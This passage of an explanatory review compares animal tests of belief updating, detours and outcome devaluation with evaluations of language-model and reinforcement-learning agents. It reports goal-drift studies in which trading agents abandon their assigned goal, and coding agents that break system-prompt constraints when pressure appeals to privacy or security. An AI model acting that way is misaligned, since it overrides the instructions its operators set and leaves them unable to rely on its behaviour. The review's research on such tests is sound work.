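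The human advantage arises partly because the researchers excluded 17 of the 58 human sessions for overall accuracy below 80%, a cutoff they did not apply to the models. In a block of average length, about 23 trials, someone who relearned each word separately would make at least four errors, one per word, and score at most 83%. A few careless mistakes would then put them below the cutoff. The exclusions therefore removed many of the people most likely to have learned word by word.

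The models and the human participants also received different feedback. According to the methods section, the open-weight models received the correct response and its reward after each trial, whatever they had predicted. A human who answered wrongly saw only a reward of $0 and had to infer the correct response. Because the models were given the new answer after a reversal, their test is closer to continuing a pattern in a text than to learning from a mistake.

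Among the open-weight models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights), larger models showed inference in a greater share of sessions. The correlation between that share and the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.83. When Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on sequences from the same task with different nonsense words, the share rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. A second kind of training, which only rearranged the models' internal representations, raised it to 43.2%. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence of how a larger or differently trained model would behave.

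This is the clearest test of belief updating among the studies here, because a model that repeats old answers responds incorrectly. It doesn't test goals, because the open-weight models were completing lines of text and the task gave them no outcome to prefer.

### Card sorting

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, also changes a hidden rule. The person matches each card to one of four others by color, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without notice. Like the two previous experiments, the test measures belief updating. Language models' results vary widely with the model and the test format.

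The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an early experiment in which ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo learned to match cards by color. When the rule changed to shape, it was right 25.1% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among four cards.

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, showed that the format alone can determine whether a model fails or succeeds. They gave the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presenting the cards as images or text and asking for an immediate answer or step-by-step reasoning first. On a scale from 0 to 1 for the number of rules completed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with text cards scored 0.10 when it answered immediately and 1.00 when it reasoned first. Humans averaged 0.95. With images and immediate answers, all three models scored between 0.02 and 0.04. A version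 that disguised the cards as alien planetary systems produced a similar gap between immediate answers and reasoning.

Their error counts also show that a model can seem flexible when it has failed to learn. Gemini 1.5 Pro made only 1.7 perseverative errors per test when it was given images and had to answer immediately, compared with 6.8 when it was given text and could reason. The first count was low because the model had almost never learned the original rule, so it could rarely persist in following it.

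Newer models do better, but their scores still depend on the format of the task. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best models matched or exceeded the range of 11 human participants when the cards were in text. Scores dropped when the cards were images, which had no comparable effect on the humans tested. Weaker models working from images made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, either drifting away from it or going back to a rule that feedback had already excluded. A simple count of errors would not distinguish this failure to keep a correct belief from a failure to change an old one.

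Keeping a written record of conclusions can help models adapt when rules change. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) tested models on Alchemy, a text game in which players work out hidden causal rules over repeated trials. When the rules changed without warning, some models learned the new ones if the researchers had prompted them to summarize their observations at regular intervals. These results make the single-letter answers in Wang and colleagues' experiment look like an important limitation. The models in that experiment had to answer at once, and they might adapt much better with room to write out their reasoning.

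### Tools that stop working

Language-model agents usually work inside a harness, software that gives the model tools and keeps a record of the session. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) built a reversal test into an ordinary task. The agent handled scheduling requests with three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at any time, and the other two returned a bare failure message. The agent was not told when the working group changed.

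Group A worked for the first 15 turns, and then group B worked instead. After turn 40, Ye copied the session into three branches with identical histories. In the reversal branch, group A worked again. In the novel branch, the agent had to find group C, which had never worked before. In the control branch, group B kept working, which showed what the agent would have done at the same point without a change. The reversal and novel branches each split again after turn 65.

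The table gives the results of the first split, averaged over 16 runs per model. The first figure in each cell is the share of calls that went to the working group, and the second is the share of turns on which the agent completed the task.

| Model | Back to A (reversal) | B continues (control) | On to C (novel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 82% / 99% | 40% / 100% | 17% / 60% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 53% / 75% | 86% / 94% | 40% / 66% |
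| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 74% / 74% | 70% / 80% | 23% / 39% |
| gpt-5.5 | 52% / 100% | 52% / 98% | 25% / 87% |

Mimo-v2.5 had evidently never given up group A. It sent 82% of its calls to A after the reversal, but only 40% to B in the control branch, where B continued to work. The change back to A happened to suit its existing routine, so without the control branch it would look like the most flexible of the four models. On average, DeepSeek showed the pattern expected from perseveration, doing well when B continued to work and worse after either change. But its individual runs were split, each tending to commit to one group early and keep using it whether or not it worked.

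GPT-5.5 sent about half its calls to the working group whether or not there had been a reversal. It tended to call several groups on the same turn and use whichever worked. It therefore scored low on focus, but it completed the task on nearly every turn in two of the three branches. The test did not penalize failed calls, so calling several groups was a reasonable precaution, though it would be wasteful in a service that charged for each call.

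GPT-5.5 could also be selective when the prompt asked for it. Ye added a "win-stay, lose-shift" instruction, which told the models to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to change groups after a failure. The overall score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so it reaches 1 only if every call goes to the working group. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek's nearly doubled to 0.74. Mimo-v2.5 only went from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini from 0.25 to 0.32. The low scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek without the instruction thus reflected their default behavior. Mimo-v2.5 and Gemini may have been unable to follow the rule, or may not have applied it.

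The tool descriptions had a similar effect. In a cloud-storage version with five groups, GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when they were described as complementary parts of one service, but an average of only 1.15 when they were described as competing providers.

The test combines belief updating with habit, and Ye carefully distinguishes the two. Going back to a tool that has stopped working counts as perseveration only if the agent had settled on that tool beforehand. Otherwise, the agent may still be exploring. In either case, it is trying to carry out the user's request, which doesn't change.

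### Habit against a new task

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changed the task, whereas the previous experiments kept the goal and changed which actions achieved it. The researchers took moments from the middle of recorded sessions in three simulated environments (a household, a science laboratory and an online shop). They replaced the task description in the prompt and left the earlier actions and the current observation in place.

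In the first experiment, they replaced it with the meaningless string "xxxx" and told the model that it could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest of the five models tested, still took an action in 81% of its responses in the household, 37% in the laboratory and 95% in the shop. In the household, the model acted in 99.7% of its responses when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as when the agent had just carried an object to a shelf, but in only 28.9% when there was still a real choice to make.

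These figures show that the model could continue a sequence without knowing its purpose. The model had no instruction to violate, so they don't show whether it would have continued against a clear one. The second experiment tested this, but only on smaller models. The researchers replaced the task with a complete new one for which the next recorded action was wrong. For instance, if the recorded agent had selected a blue product, the new task might ask for a red one. They then measured how often the model still took the recorded action at several points during 800 steps of fine-tuning on other sessions.

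In most settings this became more common as training went on. It also happened when the training examples began by restating the task, so writing out the goal was evidently not enough to control the action. In one case, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, then put the one it was holding in a drawer.

Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to prevent this. In a recorded session, the next action usually fits both the task and the preceding events, so a model can predict it from either. They added a penalty for cases where swapping the task changes the model's predictions less than it did before fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. The problem resembles CoinRun's, where reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end required the same behavior throughout training. Here,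 the model could be following either the assigned task or the habitual next step, and replacing the task is a conflict test between them.

### Returning to an assigned goal

Experiments on goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time, come closest to reversing the goal itself. *Technical Report* put language-model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent the final goal of minimizing the portfolio companies' carbon emissions, but instructed it to maximize profit first, as a means to that end, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached this size, buy low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones it had accumulated.

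The researchers varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 steps and observed the ten steps after it. They calculated two scores, each from 0 to 1. The score for drift through action measures how much less of the available money the agent put into low-emission stocks than in a comparison run, where the same model pursued low emissions from the start. If the agent invested 60% and the comparison run 80%, the score is 0.2. The score for drift through inaction measures how much more of the final portfolio is still in high-emission stocks than in the comparison run.

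Claude 3.5 Sonnet never showed drift through action in 240 runs, even when the profit phase filled over 90,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. All the models drifted more after longer profit phases, and more through inaction than through action. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right new stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones.

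An agent that keeps chasing profit may have adopted profit as its goal, or it may be repeating the pattern of its earlier messages. To find out which, the researchers altered the transcript. In one version, they replaced the whole profit phase with a single repeated token, which kept the original goal equally far back. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone was not the main cause. In another version, they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense. Drift scores rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the models were copying earlier text. However, most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

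In the nonsense version, an agent that copies the nonsense makes no trades and receives the maximum score for drift, even though it isn't pursuing profit or any other goal. A high score shows that the agent has stopped serving the assigned goal, but only its purchases and sales can show whether it is serving a different one.

Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with newer models and swapped the goals. The agent first minimized emissions, then had to return to pursuing profit. The newer models consistently identified when the temporary phase was over, and most then drifted little. The main exceptions were Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

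Models failed more often in a harder version of the test. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini complete the emissions phase and the next ten steps, during which it should have returned to pursuing profit, and then had a newer model take over its transcript and portfolio. When the emissions phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten more steps. Most of the others put each new quarter's budget into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

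Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told the agent to use the entire budget, including its current holdings. But it is weak evidence that the agent's goal changed. An agent that had adopted emissions as its goal would have spent the new money on low-emission stocks too. These agents invested it for profit, which suggests that they had the right goal but did not pursue it thoroughly. The instructions may also be partly responsible. In a related experiment, GPT-5-mini failed to return fully to pursuing profit when the prompt did not explicitly mention existing holdings, but consistently returned to it when the prompt did mention them. Giving a fresh copy of the agent the same portfolio without the transcript would help distinguish these explanations. If the copy sold the old stocks, the transcript had kept the original agent from selling them. If it didn't, the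 cause would more likely be the instructions or a general reluctance to sell.

A weak tendency to obey the system prompt does not explain the pattern either. When Menon and colleagues had a user message directly contradict the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was among the models most prone to drift. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, yet they had reliably switched to the new goal when the researchers edited the system prompt. In that earlier experiment, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the old goal, while the version that reasons before answering usually adopted the new one.

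Recovery also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and most models recovered fully after taking over a transcript that had drifted. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they also mention shorter simulations and the models' own values as possible causes.

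*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) provides more direct evidence that values play a part. It gave coding agents constraints in the system prompt, then pressured them to break those constraints. Violations increased over time when the pressure appealed to a safety-related value such as privacy or security. GPT-5 mini drifted most strongly toward such values. Haiku 4.5 followed its constraints strictly without pressure but became vulnerable to breaking them when the pressure favored safety. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Repeating earlier actions would not by itself explain why drift depends on which value the pressure favors.

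## Detour tests

In a detour test, the experimenter leaves the reward in plain sight but blocks the direct path to it, so the animal has to go around. Psychologists use these tests mainly to measure inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a strong immediate response that does not serve the goal. A detour can also help show what an agent has learned, because a fixed sequence of movements stops working once the path is blocked.

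### From a fence to a clear cylinder

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler placed food behind a wire fence and watched how chimpanzees, dogs and chickens tried to reach it. He assumed that animals instinctively head straight for food they can see, so he reasoned that an animal that first moved away from the food must have worked out the route in its mind. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, recount that the dogs and chimpanzees usually succeeded, while the chickens often tried to go through the fence. Later researchers found that chicks can make detours within days of hatching, so failure at one fence is weak evidence that a species can't make detours.

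Detours tend to be harder when the animal can see the goal clearly. Cats, dogs, mice and human infants generally get around an opaque barrier more easily than an almost identical transparent one. Chickens do better at a fence with horizontal bars than vertical ones, probably because a moving chicken sees the food more clearly through vertical bars. Detours also become easier as the goal gets farther away. The usual explanation is that the sight of nearby food pulls the animal forward, even when it knows another way.

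An animal can also learn a detour without working out the route. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed that each failed push at the barrier weakens the tendency to go straight ahead, until the tendency to go around is stronger. The delta rule describes the same kind of change. Success on the fifth attempt fits both Köhler's account and Hull's, so only the first attempt is a good test of whether the animal worked out the route beforehand.

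Most researchers now use a smaller apparatus. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and found that the cylinder task was the most common test of inhibitory control. It has two stages:

1. The experimenter puts food inside an opaque tube that lies sideways in front of the animal, and the animal learns to take the food from an open end.
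2. The experimenter swaps the tube for a transparent one of the same shape. If the animal reaches or pecks at the clear wall before it goes to an opening, the trial counts as an error.

The opaque stage shows that the animal has the skill to get the food, so a lack of skill can't explain its errors with the clear tube. In van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues (2019), *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*, young pheasants pecked at the opaque tube 0.6 times on average in their last trial with it, and at the clear tube 31 times in their first.

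### A comparison of 36 species

*The evolution of self-control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) reported results from 567 animals of 36 species on the cylinder task and a companion test called A-not-B. In the A-not-B test, which Jean Piaget devised for infants, the animal first learns to find food under cup A. The experimenter then moves the food to cup B while the animal watches. Looking under A again counts as an error. The test is a very short reversal, except that the animal sees the change.

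Species with larger brains did better. Absolute brain volume predicted scores best, and much better than brain volume relative to body size. Among primates, species that ate a wider range of foods also did better, but living in larger groups made no clear difference.

Researchers soon found exceptions to the link with brain size. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reported that these birds matched great apes, whose brains are much larger, on the cylinder task. Among the birds, however, those with larger brains did score higher, as Chappell (2016) points out in *Bird brains*. MacLean and colleagues' data also included five Asian elephants, whose brains are far larger than an ape's but whose average score was zero, according to Loyant and colleagues.

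The A-not-B results also depend on more than inhibitory control. A reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025), found that monkeys and apes were the only group to score above chance on this test, but it included only three bird species. Loyant and colleagues describe an experiment in which New Caledonian crows did about as well as primates after learning to track food as a person's hand moved it. Untrained birds may therefore look under cup A because they didn't follow the food to cup B, rather than because they lack inhibitory control.

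It is also doubtful that the two tests measure the same ability. Species that did well on one tended to do well on the other, but other researchers reanalyzed the scores of individual animals and found no correlation. Both findings can be true. Captive apes, for example, may do well on both tests because they are used to experimenters who sit behind clear panels and move food by hand. That would raise the average for apes on both tests, even if the apes that did better on one did no better on the other.

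Researchers also disagree about whether to call this ability self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) welcomes the data but argues that they give no insight into how self-control evolved. Loyant and colleagues reserve the term for choices in which the better option has a drawback, such as having to wait for a larger reward. A bird at a clear tube faces no such choice, because pecking at the wall never gets it a reward.

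### What the pheasants had learned

Researchers seldom know how much glass or plastic an animal has seen before a test. Pheasants are useful here because many chicks can hatch on the same day and grow up in identical pens. In *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) gave 81 young pheasants two detour tasks, one with a mealworm inside a cylinder and the other with a mealworm behind a barrier. In each task, the birds had four trials with an opaque apparatus and then three with a clear one. Some birds started with the cylinder and others with the barrier.

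If both tests measure inhibitory control, a bird that pecks little at one clear wall should peck little at the other. The two peck counts had a correlation of only 0.12, and the times the birds took to reach the worm had a correlation of 0.18. Neither was reliably different from zero, although a second analysis found moderate consistency in the times.

Loyant and colleagues note that unreliable scores weaken the correlation between two tests even when both measure the same thing, so low correlations do not prove that the tests measure different abilities. Suppose that two tests measure the same ability, but luck and mood affect the scores so much that repeating either test gives a correlation of only 0.3 with the first attempt. The expected correlation between the two tests is then also 0.3. The pheasant scores came from single trials, so they may have been this noisy. Whether the tests measure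 different abilities or are just noisy, a bird's score on one of them is weak evidence of its inhibitory control in general.

Experience had a clearer effect. Birds that had already used one transparent apparatus pecked less on their first trial with the other and reached the worm sooner. They were also about three days older by then, but van Horik and colleagues think age is unlikely to explain the difference. The birds had apparently learned something general about transparent objects. A species that lives among windows could therefore seem to have more inhibitory control than one that doesn't.

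In the 2019 experiment, van Horik and colleagues tested another explanation for improvement, that the birds learn a routine such as "go left". They gave 62 pheasants two trials with the clear cylinder, ten with a clear barrier, and then one more with the cylinder. For 37 birds, the barrier stayed on the same side of the test chamber, so the same movements always worked. For the other 25, it alternated between left and right. In the final cylinder trial, the first group pecked about 58% less than before and the second about 4% more.

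The researchers conclude that practicing a fixed response improves scores on detour tests, but their own check makes this explanation less certain. Before the final cylinder trial, they removed the clear panel from the barrier and left its frame standing. A bird that had only learned a routine should have walked around the empty frame, but 26 of the 37 birds trained with a stationary barrier went straight through, as did 23 of the 25 trained with a moving one. These birds improved at least as much on the cylinder as the others. The groups also differed from the start of barrier training, as the moving-barrier group pecked more on the first trial, before the barrier had moved. Because every group received barrier training, it is hard to tell whether one kind helped or the other did harm.

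Still, the experiment shows that scores on the cylinder task can change greatly after a few days with a different apparatus. Researchers therefore cannot treat a single score as a fixed trait of the animal.

Loyant and colleagues recommend that researchers state which response the animal has to hold back and check that its errors are of that kind. In the A-not-B test, researchers can add a third cup that never holds food. An animal that goes back to cup A has repeated its old response, while one that looks under the third cup is probably guessing or not paying attention. Researchers should also repeat each test after an interval and use several tests that differ in their other demands. Using several tests helps because scores can differ widely between them. Great apes, for example, were close to perfect on the cylinder and A-not-B tests but averaged only 24% on one in which pushing the door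 nearest the food knocks the food out of reach. Finally, experimenters should control for other influences, including experience, hunger and boldness.

Running an animal through more detour trials gives a more reliable score but also teaches the animal the test. With an AI agent, the experimenter can avoid this by resetting the agent between trials.

### A-not-B for language models

In *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) adapted the A-not-B test for language models. They wrote prompts containing 3 to 25 two-option multiple-choice questions with their answers, followed by another for the model to answer. In the A-not-B version, option A was correct in all the examples and option B was correct in the final question. In the ordinary version, the researchers did not arrange the answers this way.

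The table shows the percentage of final questions each model answered correctly after 25 examples, first with ordinary examples and then with the A-not-B version.

| Model | Arithmetic | Common sense | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 36 → 6 | 92 → 62 | 96 → 90 |
| Llama3-70b | 28 → 24 | 92 → 90 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen1.5-7b | 86 → 92 | 98 → 96 | 96 → 94 |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 50 → 28 | 94 → 92 | 92 → 94 |

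Han and colleagues conclude that the models have no more inhibitory control than infants, but the arithmetic results only weakly support this. Guessing between two options would give 50%, and three of the four models scored no better even with ordinary examples, so they evidently could not solve many of the problems. When a model cannot solve a problem, there is some reason to choose A if A has been correct 25 times in a row. The pattern made little difference on the science questions, which the models could answer. The best evidence for a failure of inhibition is Llama3-8b's drop from 92% to 62% on common sense, because the 92% score shows that it could answer most of those questions.

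The two tests also differ in that an infant sees the toy go under the second cup, whereas the model has to work out the correct answer. Asking Llama3-8b to explain its reasoning raised its score on the arithmetic A-not-B questions from 6% to 18%, but it scored only 48% when it explained its reasoning without any examples.

Qwen1.5-7b, the exception in the table, seemed to benefit from the misleading arithmetic examples. When the researchers swapped the letters, so that B was correct in the examples and A at the end, its accuracy fell by 15% relative to the ordinary version. They attribute the difference to a preference for one of the letters, acquired in training. If they had tested only one arrangement of the letters, this preference would have looked like inhibitory control.

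All four models are now old, and larger ones were generally less affected. An error shows that a pattern in the prompt overrode the model's knowledge or filled a gap in it, not that the model had a different goal.

### The Animal-AI Environment

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a virtual laboratory built so that AI agents can take animal tests. The agent, a small sphere, looks for food in a square arena. It sees an image of what is in front of it and can move forward or backward and turn. Touching a green sphere earns a reward, while red spheres and colored zones on the floor carry penalties. The agent also loses a little reward at each step, so, like a hungry animal, it has reason to hurry.

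Experimenters describe each test in a short text file that gives the position, size and color of every object. The objects include walls that the agent must go around and cylinders that it can move through. Both come in opaque and transparent versions. To recreate Köhler's fence, an experimenter can put a clear wall between the agent and a green sphere. For a cylinder task, the sphere can go inside an opaque tube in training and a clear one at test.

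The environment's usual score is less informative than the one psychologists use. An agent passes a test if it collects enough reward, so it could pass even if it bumped into a transparent wall many times before finding the way around. But the software can also record the agent's position at every step, so an experimenter could reconstruct its path and count the collisions.

In 2019, the environment's creators used it for a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. The test set contained 300 tasks, each in three variants, divided equally among ten categories. The categories ranged from finding food in an open arena to causal reasoning, and one consisted of obstacles. Entrants could train their agents however they liked but did not see the tests. Halfway through the competition, the best entries were passing about 40% of the tests, while people passed nearly all of them.

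In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), a later paper on an updated version of the environment, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues compared the two best entries with 59 children aged 6 to 10. The children did significantly better overall, but the agents were better at finding food in the open and about as good at choosing between rewards. Causal reasoning, remembering hidden objects and comparing quantities were hard for both groups.

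The researchers also trained two agents. One used Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of how its surroundings change and uses it to choose actions. The other used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. Both trained for 25 million steps on one variant of every task, so they had already practiced a third of the final tests. Dreamer-v3 still beat random movement in only four of the ten categories, which did not include obstacles. It would have placed 25th out of 64 in the competition, two places above a hand-written program that steered toward food. PPO would have placed 61st, one place below an agent that moved at random.

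The two best competition entries used customized versions of PPO, so these results don't show that PPO is a poor method. Those entries used different training levels and sharper images, and the winner trained for 70 million steps. Beyret and colleagues had warned that a score reflects both the learning method and the training levels. In an early demonstration, they trained one agent on simple mazes and another on arenas with randomly placed walls. The maze agent solved 99% of new mazes of the kind it had trained on, but only 41% of circular ones. The agent trained on random walls did worse on both kinds of maze, solving 64% and 39%, though its performance varied less.

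The pheasant experiments suggest that researchers should also report how much experience an agent has had with transparent walls, because an agent that has never encountered one has no way to know that it cannot go through.

The scores date from 2019 to 2023, so they do not show how current agents would do. Any program that can choose one of nine actions after each observation can control the sphere. Voudouris and colleagues note that researchers have also used the environment to evaluate language models that accept images.

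### Placing a barrier between two goals

If an agent takes a new route to the same object on its first attempt at a detour, its earlier success did not come from following a fixed sequence of movements.

An agent can pass a detour test without a map of its surroundings or a picture of the goal in mind. Kabadayi and colleagues describe robots that took a test designed for chicks. Each robot detected the goal through a barrier, then had to turn away from it and choose one of four compartments, two of which led to the goal. Of 24 robots, 22 chose correctly by reacting to what they sensed as they moved, with no internal record of where the goal was.

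A successful detour does not show which goal the agent is pursuing. If an experimenter puts an obstacle in the middle of a CoinRun level and leaves the coin at the right-hand end, the agent has to get past the obstacle whether it is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. To tell the two goals apart, the experimenter has to place the obstacle so that each goal requires a different route.

In a small example grid, the agent starts at S and moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right. C is the coin and # is a wall. In training, the walls vary, but the coin is always in the right-hand column, in the cell the agent can reach in the fewest moves.

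```
Training        Test 1          Test 2

. . . . .       . . . # .       . . . . .
. . . . .       . # . # .       . # # # #
S . . . C       S # . . C       S # . . C
. . . . .       . # . # .       . # . # .
. . . . .       . . . # .       . . . # .
```

In test 1, the only way into the right-hand column is through the coin's cell. In test 2, the upper path leads to the top right corner in six moves but stops there, and the lower path leads to the coin in eight. The coin is in the same place in all three grids.

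| What the agent has learned | Training | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right four times | Coin in 4 moves | Stuck at the wall | Stuck at the wall |
| Reach the right-hand column | Coin in 4 moves | Coin in 8 moves | Corner in 6 moves, no coin |
| Reach the coin | Coin in 4 moves | Coin in 8 moves | Coin in 8 moves |

Test 1 is an ordinary detour test. It identifies an agent that only repeats its movements, but it cannot distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that pursues the right-hand column. Test 2 is a conflict test, in which the agent's first move helps distinguish these two. An agent that pursues the coin should go down, while one that pursues the column should go up, because the lower path to that column is two moves longer.

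The agent could still move up for other reasons. It might favor going up, which the experimenter can check by turning the grid upside down. It might be unable to follow the longer path, which the experimenter can check by blocking the upper path and seeing whether the agent reaches the coin by the lower one. Or it might be pursuing the coin but not have noticed that the upper path is a dead end. In that case a competent agent should turn back at the corner, whereas an agent that pursues the column has no reason to leave. Test 2 also cannot separate "reach the right-hand column" from "keep going right", since both favor the upper path. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals in CoinRun by letting the agent pass through the end wall.

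The same idea could improve the original CoinRun test, in which the coin was often on the way to the end. If the experimenter put the coin in a side chamber that opened away from that route, an agent would rarely collect it by accident.

A failed detour usually reveals less about an agent's goal than a successful one, because the agent may not have recognized the barrier or may have been unable to find the other route. Some learners, for example, adapt at once when a reward changes but not when a path does. AI researchers call these capability failures. A failure can still indicate the goal if the candidate goals lie in different directions. The pheasants that pecked at the clear barrier always pecked toward the mealworm, which showed what they were after. In test 2, however, an agent that pushes against the wall beside its starting point is heading toward both the coin and the right-hand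 column, so it could be pursuing either one.

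## Tests that make a trained reward worthless

Outcome devaluation makes a reward worthless to an animal and tests whether the animal keeps working for it, whereas a reversal or a detour changes how the animal can get the reward. Devaluation is the animal test aimed most directly at goals, because an animal that presses a lever to get food should stop once it no longer wants the food.

### One lever and two foods

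Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. They also gave the rats a second kind that didn't depend on pressing the lever. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.

The researchers then conditioned an aversion to one of the foods. The usual method is to make a rat ill after it eats the food, often with an injection of lithium chloride. The experimental group came to dislike the food it had worked for, and the control group came to dislike the other one. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer delivered anything, and the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

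Without the control group, this result could be explained by illness making rats less active or less hungry. But both groups had acquired an aversion to a familiar food, and later tests confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed only in which food they disliked, so the rats must have connected the lever with a particular food. The experimental group also had no chance to learn that pressing the lever now led to something unpleasant, so these rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever gives this food and that this food is bad.

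Psychologists call an action goal-directed when the animal performs it for the outcome it expects. A habitual action is a response to a cue that was present when the action earned rewards, and it continues even if the outcome has lost its value.

The test has to withhold the food because even a habit weakens when it produces something the animal now dislikes. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed a lever as much as other rats while it delivered nothing, but less than the others once it delivered pellets again. An experimenter who tested the rats only with pellets would have mistaken a habit for a goal-directed action.

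Continued pressing is also ambiguous on its own, because the animal may not have learned the aversion. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing after devaluation but went to the food tray less often. They had evidently learned the aversion to the pellets, but it did not affect their pressing.

Researchers can also change an outcome's value by making the animal hungrier or thirstier, but the animal may first need to experience the outcome while hungrier or thirstier. Rats that were made thirstier favored the action that had earned the outcome they had already sampled while very thirsty. So the thirsty bird that should switch to the tube of water might fail to do so at first, even if it knows where the water is.

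### Longer training

The best-known finding from these tests is that moderately trained rats press a lever less for a devalued food, while extensively trained rats often press as much as before. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans.

The evidence is mixed. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes five attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in healthy people by training them far beyond what the task required, all of which failed. These failures show that repetition alone is an unreliable way to create habits in a laboratory, though they don't show that people have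 no habits.

The reward schedule probably also matters. On a ratio schedule, food arrives after a certain number of presses, so faster pressing brings more food. On an interval schedule, a press produces food only after some time has passed, so extra presses bring little more. Devaluation tends to reduce pressing more after training on a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule. Two animals that received the same number of rewards can therefore differ in how much the outcome controls their behavior.

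Even clear persistence need not come from a strong habit, because a person who doesn't know what an action produces has no reason to stop when that outcome loses its value. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Gillan and colleagues on patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did, but they knew less about which outcome each response earned. After learning that some outcomes were now worthless, they more often kept responding for them. Gillan and colleagues attributed this to weak goal-directed control and too much reliance on habit. De Wit and colleagues took their own five failures as evidence that weak goal-directed control is the better explanation.

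### Three ways to store what an action is worth

Reinforcement learning explains more exactly why some learners respond to devaluation. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish three kinds of learner.

A model-free learner stores a value for each action and updates it only after taking that action. It uses the delta rule, but adds the discounted value of the next situation to the reward it has just received. A model-based learner stores where each step leads and how much reward each place gives. Each time it has to choose, it calculates the values again by working through the steps.

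The third kind uses a successor representation, which stores how often the learner expects to visit each later place but not the individual steps that lead there. It stores rewards separately and combines the two:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to place s′ that the learner expects when it starts from place s, with later visits counting for less. R(s′) is the reward at s′.

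Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues (2017) that can separate the three. In a simplified version, door 1 leads through a corridor to a red room that pays $10. Door 2 leads through another corridor to a blue room that pays $1. Everyone learns to prefer door 1. In the next phase, the learner always starts in one of the corridors and never sees the doors, and the experimenter makes one of two changes:

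- In the reward change, the red room now pays $1 and the blue room $10.
- In the route change, each room pays what it did before, but the first corridor now leads to the blue room and the second to the red one.

The learner then chooses between the doors without feedback. Door 2 is now the better choice in both cases. The table shows each learner's value estimate for each door, ignoring discounting.

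| Learner | What it has stored about the doors | After the reward change | After the route change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Door 1 is worth $10, door 2 is worth $1 | $10 and $1, picks door 1 | $10 and $1, picks door 1 |
| Successor representation | Door 1 ends in the red room, door 2 in the blue room | $1 and $10, picks door 2 | $10 and $1, picks door 1 |
| Model-based | Each door opens onto its own corridor | $1 and $10, picks door 2 | $1 and $10, picks door 2 |

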